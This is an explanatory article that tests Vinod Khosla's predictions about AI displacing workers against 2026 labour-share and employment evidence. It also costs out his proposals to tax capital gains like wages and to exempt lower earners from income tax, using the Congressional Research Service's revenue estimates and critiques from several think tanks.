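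The 2014 argument assumes that once machines have better judgment than workers, nobody will need the workers. Radiology shows how much can come between better machine judgment and job loss. Herpfer concludes that most jobs are fairly safe in the medium run, but he says the job will last only "until AI is fully able to do the entirety of all the tasks". Khosla expects AI to reach that point, so the two disagree mostly about when.

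### Workers' share of the economy

Khosla claimed more broadly that labour would lose value relative to capital. The obvious measure of this is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. In the United States it was at a record low of 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If the fourth quarter is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which the labour share was below half.

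The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) has its own measure, which divides pay by output in the nonfarm business sector. It was 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The two figures differ because they cover different parts of the economy, so the gap between them is not evidence of a fall.

This fall in workers' share of income looks like what Khosla described, with profits growing much faster than pay, but it began long before AI could have caused it. A chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that the Bureau's measure peaked at 66.2% in 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. At least nine of the roughly thirteen percentage points lost since the peak had therefore been lost by the 2010s, well before ChatGPT. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, according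 to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). GDN Online lists globalisation and weaker trade unions among the causes.

AI may explain some of the latest drop in the labor share. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows that the share was lower than a year earlier in each of the five quarters to the third quarter of 2026, when it was down 1.6%. Scheid (2026) of S&P Global attributes the drop to rising productivity, "thanks at least in part to increased adoption of AI". Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026) cites a dissenting view from Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, who says the productivity gains so far predate AI.

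Productivity figures aren't enough to decide between them. The 3.6% in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) is a single quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate. Over the whole year to that quarter, productivity rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is respectable growth, but far less than we would expect if machines were taking over most of the work. Businesses have been producing more with roughly the same hours. The totals look the same whether this comes from greater efficiency, better use of existing staff or early effects of AI, all of which Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) suggests as possible causes.

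AI could also lower the labour share without replacing anyone. If the companies that sell chips and computing power make huge profits, wages become a smaller fraction of total income even if every worker keeps the same job and pay. Khosla also predicted those profits, so that part of his forecast could be coming true even if his prediction about workers is not.

The labour share also doesn't measure income disparity, which is Khosla's real subject, because it counts a chief executive's salary as labour income and a pensioner's dividends as capital income. The Bureau's figures do show that workers have gained little from the growth. Their hourly pay, after inflation, fell 0.1% over the year to the second quarter of 2026.

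### Young workers in exposed jobs

To isolate the effect of AI, researchers have to compare occupations that it can largely do with occupations that it can't. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University did this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations after late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and were less evident where they use it as an assistant.

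In 2014, Khosla criticised Brynjolfsson and other economists for missing how machine learning differs from earlier technology. Brynjolfsson's study is now among the better evidence for Khosla's argument, but it can't prove that AI was the cause. Technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic and the later rise in interest rates could also have contributed, though the Stanford group found the same pattern after accounting for changes at individual firms and after excluding technology companies. Pay hardly changed, which fits Khosla's account less well because he expected wages to fall along with demand for workers.

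*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), by Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, looked at the whole American labour market and found a much smaller effect. The mix of occupations had changed only a little faster since ChatGPT appeared than it did when computers and the internet arrived, and some of the change had started before ChatGPT. The two results are compatible, because workers in their early twenties in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce. But both studies stop in 2025, and AI agents have become far more capable since then.

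Experience seems to have protected workers in the Stanford data, which partly fits Khosla's picture of the best in each profession doing well. But if firms stop hiring beginners, they will eventually run short of experienced people or come to depend on machines for that work as well. Khosla did not consider that a profession could shrink this way without anyone being dismissed.

### His dates

In 2017 Khosla estimated that AI would not materially affect inequality before September 2027. The evidence to December 2026 is consistent with this. There are signs of harm to one group of workers, and AI may have deepened a fall in the labour share, but no one can confidently attribute a large effect to AI. If later research attributes much of the recent fall to AI, his estimate will have been slightly too late.

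Khosla has since become bolder. Lichtenberg reports that in March 2026 he told Fortune's editor, Alyson Shontell, that AI would be able to do 80% of jobs from about 2030, and in the same sentence put the share at two-thirds. He didn't say how he had arrived at either number. Because the forecast is about what AI will be able to do, it could come true in 2030 with most people still at work, as the radiologists are.

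Khosla said that labour accounts for $15 trillion of American output, which "will mostly go away", and he expects the years from 2030 to 2040 to be "really chaotic". His figure is about right, as labour's share is 49.6% of a $33 trillion economy, or a little over $16 trillion. For most of that to disappear would require a complete break with the present trend. Falling at 1.6% a year, the labour share would take more than 40 years to halve.

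Such a break is possible, and radiology may be a poor guide to how it would begin. Khosla's list of jobs that AI will do better than people includes chip design and sales as well as medicine. Most of these jobs require no licence, and no public insurer requires a person to complete the work, so employers could adopt a better machine as soon as they trusted it.

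## From the essay to Khosla's tax and basic-income proposals

Khosla has argued since 2014 that governments may have to share out AI's gains. For a decade he treated this as a distant prospect and advised against hurrying. In 2026 he proposed tax rates and dates, and said the plan would cost the government nothing. Published estimates suggest it would cost a great deal. He proposed a cheaper version in June.

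### From "last resort" to "crucial"

In the 2014 essay on the Khosla Ventures site, Khosla wrote that redistribution would probably be necessary "but it should be the last resort". He was more interested in rules that already favour one side, which a government could change to help workers. For example, a research tax credit favours new ideas, and generous equipment write-offs favour capital over labour. He also warned against "premature action at a national scale that may be drastic or irreversible".

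In 2017, Khosla committed to very little. He wrote that robot taxes and a universal basic income (UBI) "may become valuable tools", but he relied more on voters to correct disparity. He warned the Tea Party, the American movement against taxes and public spending, about the "developing hurricane". By the 2020 Rotman interview, he no longer called redistribution a last resort.

Khosla's September 2024 essay, *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, was more definite. He wrote that UBI "could become crucial" as AI reduces the need for labour, but he thought it impractical for now and mentioned Argentina and Venezuela as countries that had ignored economic limits. He expected growth to make it affordable eventually, and calculated that output per person would reach about $1 million if the economy grew by 5% a year for 50 years. The compounding is roughly right, but the growth rate is an assumption and is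 two and a half times the 2% he starts from. He also suggested "transition funds" modelled on Norway's oil fund.

In the same essay he repeated his warning about premature national action almost word for word and called for "small policy changes this next decade". Thirteen months later, he told the TechCrunch Disrupt conference that the government should take 10% of every public company for "a national pool for the people". He got the idea from President Trump's decision to take a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, according to The American Bazaar (2025).

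### The plan of 2026

The top US federal tax rate is 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains, the profits from selling assets held for more than a year. In February 2026 Khosla asked on X whether the country should abolish the difference. The next day he wrote that doing so, with "a few other tweaks", could remove 125 million taxpayers from the rolls and still be revenue-neutral, TechSpot reported. The tweaks included ending tax-free borrowing against assets that have risen in value.

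By March, Khosla had specified an income threshold and a start date. "Nobody pays income tax below $100,000 a year starting 2030," he said in an interview described by Gioino (2026) in *Vinod Khosla thinks future presidential candidates should run on removing income tax*. He now put the number of beneficiaries at 123 million, but returned to 125 million later that month.

Khosla argues for equal rates on the grounds that the lower rate on capital gains was an incentive to invest when capital was scarce. "We don't have that problem today," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Capital Brief. He also argued that in an economy with extreme abundance, people can care less about efficiency and more about equity. In 2017 he had said that change was decades away, but now he wanted to act on it within four years.

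The March plan's income tax exemption would do nothing for a radiologist or clerk who loses a job to AI and finds no other, which is an odd gap given the plan's purpose. Many low earners would gain nothing either, because they already owe no federal income tax. Gioino cites an estimate by the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, that 40% of households, about 76 million, owe none for 2025. They would still pay the payroll taxes that fund Social Security and Medicare.

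Khosla addressed the gap in a Financial Times article in June, which Kritik Bakis republished as *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates* (2026). He now proposed taxing capital gains at ordinary rates after 2028, which he thought could raise about $400 billion a year. The money would first replace part of the income lost by people whose work AI had affected. Anything left would refund the income tax of Americans earning under $75,000, rather than $100,000. He estimated that this group included about 75 million people and paid about $75 billion in income tax.

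He also proposed a 20% tax, starting in 2030, on AI computing and on revenue from robots that replace workers, though he wrote that he was "not a fan of innovation taxes". He wanted near-free AI doctors, tutors and legal aid for everyone, and eventually a sovereign wealth fund that would own shares in AI companies for the public.

Khosla has dropped his advice to wait but kept three other positions. He has never wanted to slow the technology down for the sake of fairness. He has always held that tax rules already favor some people over others, and in June he described the present code as "already redistributing, just upward". He also still believes that capitalism needs voters' permission, though his warning is now sharper. In March he said that if 80% of people are left behind, "they will revoke capitalism", according to Fortune (2026).

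### Whether it pays for itself

The Congressional Research Service's *Capital Gains Tax Options* (2026) contains most of the information needed to test the March plan. The Service estimates that raising the capital gains tax rate from 20% to 25% would have raised $69.4 billion in 2025 if nobody had changed their behaviour. Khosla wants to close a gap of 17 percentage points at the top. Scaling the estimate in proportion (69.4 × 17 ÷ 5) gives about $236 billion a year.

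That is an overestimate, partly because many people who sell assets are not in the top bracket. Someone who pays 15% on gains and 24% on the last dollar of their wages would face an increase of nine points, not 17. Investors also sell less when the rate goes up, and if they keep an asset until they die, nobody pays income tax on the gain they made.

Economists describe this response with an elasticity, the percentage by which taxable gains fall when the tax rate rises by 1%. In the Service's formula, revenue at a tax rate *t* is proportional to *t* × e^(−*bt*), where *b* measures how strongly sellers respond. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which produces Congress's official revenue estimates, sets *b* at 3.1. At that value, the five-point increase raises only $19.6 billion. Under the same formula, a rate of 37% raises about $26 billion, only a third more from an increase more than three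 times as large. With the committee's figure, revenue peaks at a rate of about 32% and then falls.

Against that, the government would give up income tax revenue. According to IRS data for 2022, the three quarters of taxpayers who earned less than about $100,000 paid roughly 13% of all federal income tax, or around $270 billion. Gioino's article gives a figure of "at most" $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion, which is far too high, because it would mean that these people pay between 38% and 54% of the $2.6 trillion total. The bottom half of earners pay only 3%. *Jeff Bezos wants the bottom half of earners to pay zero income* (Fore, 2026) reports that Bezos, Amazon's founder, used that figure to argue for exempting them.

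The table sets the cost against the yield of a 37% rate, calculated with the Service's formula and four assumptions about sellers.

| Assumption about sellers | Extra revenue a year | Share of the $270 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| No change in behaviour | $236 billion | 87% |
| Congressional Research Service, lower response | $166 billion | 61% |
| Agersnap and Zidar | $127 billion | 47% |
| Joint Committee on Taxation | $26 billion | 10% |

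These figures are rough because they combine gains from 2025 with taxes from 2022 and apply the full 17 points to everyone. Khosla could narrow the shortfall by including dividends, which also get the lower rates and which shareholders can't postpone by not selling. But higher rates on capital gains would not pay for the exemption even if no investor changed their behavior. The "few other tweaks" would have to raise at least $34 billion a year, and possibly more than $240 billion.

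The cost also depends on what the $100,000 limit means. Khosla seems to mean that people who earn up to that amount would pay nothing, since he later said "anybody making $100,000 or less doesn't pay any taxes". Taken literally, this creates a cliff. At 2026 rates, a single worker whose pay rose from $99,999 to $100,001 would owe about $13,000. Congress could phase in the tax above the limit, but that would cost more.

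Exempting everyone's first $100,000 would avoid the cliff but at least double the cost, because the richest quarter of taxpayers would benefit too. There are nearly 40 million of them, and each would save at least $7,600 if married and filing jointly, or about $13,000 if single.

The June version is easier to afford, although Khosla's numbers are still too favourable. His $400 billion is well above even the Service's $236 billion estimate, which assumes no change in behaviour. Raising that much would require Americans to realise, or cash in, about $2.4 trillion of gains a year, compared with the $1.4 trillion implied by the Service's estimate. An AI boom might eventually produce gains that large. His $75 billion for the refunds also looks low, because it is close to what the bottom half of taxpayers pay. In 2022 that half earned less than about $50,000, while the refunds would cover incomes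 up to $75,000.

Even so, $127 billion would cover refunds of that size and leave some money for displaced workers. That money would not last long if Khosla is right about jobs. Replacing half of a $60,000 salary for 10 million people, only about 6% of the American workforce, would cost $300 billion a year. Since he would pay displaced workers first, the refunds he offers other voters would disappear just as AI began to displace workers on the scale he expects.

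### How far sellers hold back

The range in the table comes from a long dispute among economists. Ole Agersnap and Owen Zidar studied American states that changed their taxes between 1980 and 2016, allowing for people who moved between states. They found that the response shrinks over time. Nine or ten years after a change, their results imply an elasticity of about 0.31 at a 22% tax rate, compared with the Joint Committee's 0.68.

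Much of the disagreement is about timing. In 1986 Congress raised the tax on capital gains starting in 1987, and investors rushed to sell before the increase took effect. Realised gains rose from $170.6 billion in 1985 to $324.4 billion in 1986, then fell to $144.2 billion in 1987. The fall was mostly due to investors selling earlier, so comparing only 1986 and 1987 would overstate how much the tax reduced sales. The Congressional Research Service thinks that studies with high estimates still pick up some of this timing effect.

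The Service also has a simpler argument. In the long run people can't cash in more gains than they have, and they already cash in about 61% of them. Abolishing the tax, along with every other cost of selling, could therefore increase realised gains by about two thirds at most. The study with the highest estimate implies that they would more than quadruple. From this limit the Service derives a maximum elasticity of 0.34, or 0.19 if people would never sell a fifth of their gains anyway. (The summary of its report gives the revenue for these two figures the wrong way round. The table in the body has $43.6 billion for 0.34 and $54.7 billion for 0.19, as it should, because a stronger response means less revenue.)

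Not all recent research agrees. Tim Dowd and Robert McClelland's 2024 result works out at 0.71, slightly above the scorekeeper's figure. But the ceiling is hard to dispute because it doesn't depend on a statistical model, and it suggests that Congress has been underestimating how much a higher rate would raise.

The treatment of gains at death may matter more than any of these estimates. President Biden proposed a top rate of 39.6% for people with incomes above $1 million, together with a tax on their gains when they die. According to the Service, the Joint Committee would probably have estimated that the higher rate would lose money, but the tax at death could have greatly reduced the incentive to hold assets instead of selling them. Khosla's proposal to tax borrowing against unsold assets would make holding them less attractive, but owners will still have a financial reason to wait as long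 as death wipes out the tax on their gains.

### Whether to act before the jobs go

Other critics oppose any change to the tax code in response to AI. In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, published in June 2026, Daniel Bunn and Muresiano (2026) named Khosla among those calling for drastic changes. Both work at the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours low rates on broad tax bases. They call the forecasts of mass displacement "pure speculation" and point out that American employers made about 63 million hires in 2025, roughly matching the number of workers who left jobs. They argue that taxes on computing, which Khosla proposed ten days later, would penalise firms for adopting better tools, and that existing taxes will collect a share of AI's gains when investors sell their stock.

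The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) similarly argues that the tax base would erode only if labour's share of income fell dramatically for many years. It expects most displaced workers to find other jobs and would rather spend on training.

Waiting is risky because taxes on labour provide two thirds of federal revenue, according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a RAND brief on options for stabilising the tax base. If AI replaced many workers, the government would lose revenue under the present tax code just as more people needed its help. Many investors never sell their assets, which weakens the Tax Foundation's reply that investors will pay tax when they sell.

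Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a longer RAND study, simulated AI displacing 10% of the workforce and all of it. Higher corporate profits did not make up for the lost taxes on labour, and corporate rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on wages. Even if the displaced workers found jobs with similar pay, the shock to the budget would be equivalent to that of a recession. This weakens ITIF's argument, because even a successful transition could be expensive.

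The RAND researchers recommend relying less on taxing labour income, which supports Khosla's general direction, but they suggest corporate and excise taxes instead. They also found that losing highly paid office jobs would do disproportionate harm to revenue, which is a problem for Khosla's March plan. Under that plan, only people earning over $100,000 would still pay tax on their wages, and they include the doctors and engineers whom Khosla expects AI to replace.

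The other weakness is that there may be fewer capital gains to tax if AI makes expertise almost free, as Khosla expects. Price and Suresh warn that if many firms can use capable AI at close to cost, competition may hold down both prices and profits. In the June article, Khosla predicts falling prices by 2035 and enormous corporate wealth after that, but he doesn't explain how the companies will stay so profitable.

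### California and the politics of abundance

Khosla supports taxing the rich but opposes one such proposal in his own state. A health workers' union backed a measure for California's November 2026 ballot that would impose a one-time 5% tax on the assets of residents worth more than $1 billion. Supporters said it could raise $100 billion and offset federal cuts to healthcare. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley legend Vinod Khosla has ‘no plans to leave California’* that Khosla called it "silly" and compared the state to a junkie who takes one shot and gives up years of future revenue. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had already taken steps to cut their ties with the state.

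Khosla's preference for federal taxes is reasonable, because it is much easier to leave California than the United States. But investors can also avoid a federal tax on gains by not selling, and he has paid less attention to that. His own proposal to take 10% of every public company is also a wealth tax, and it would be twice the size of California's for anyone whose fortune is all in listed shares. It would not apply to private companies, in which venture capitalists like him do much of their investing.

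Taxing gains like wages would nevertheless cost Khosla money, as Gioino notes. Venture capitalists receive much of their pay as a share of their funds' profits, most of which is taxed at the lower rate. He could still benefit overall if the plan made people more willing to accept AI. City AM's *OpenAI investor calls for tax overhaul as AI reshapes jobs market* reported that he presented the exemption as a way to ease the fear of losing work. *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla thinks 80% of jobs could vanish* (Munis, 2026) reported that he told the same Washington forum that "the single biggest danger to AI adoption is politics". Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator on the panel with him, was unenthusiastic about rewriting the tax code and said Congress was "a little better at the near term".

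That July, Elon Musk predicted that AI would make money irrelevant by 2036. Khosla replied that this would happen "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*). The remark fits both of his motives, since voters who feel cheated could block AI and the fortunes people make from it.

OpenAI published similar ideas in April, including a public wealth fund and a shift from taxing labour to taxing capital. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called its paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*. Khosla, who invested in OpenAI, could be suspected of the same motive, but he has been more specific than the company, which did not say what rate corporations should pay. He has named a rate that he would have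 to pay himself.
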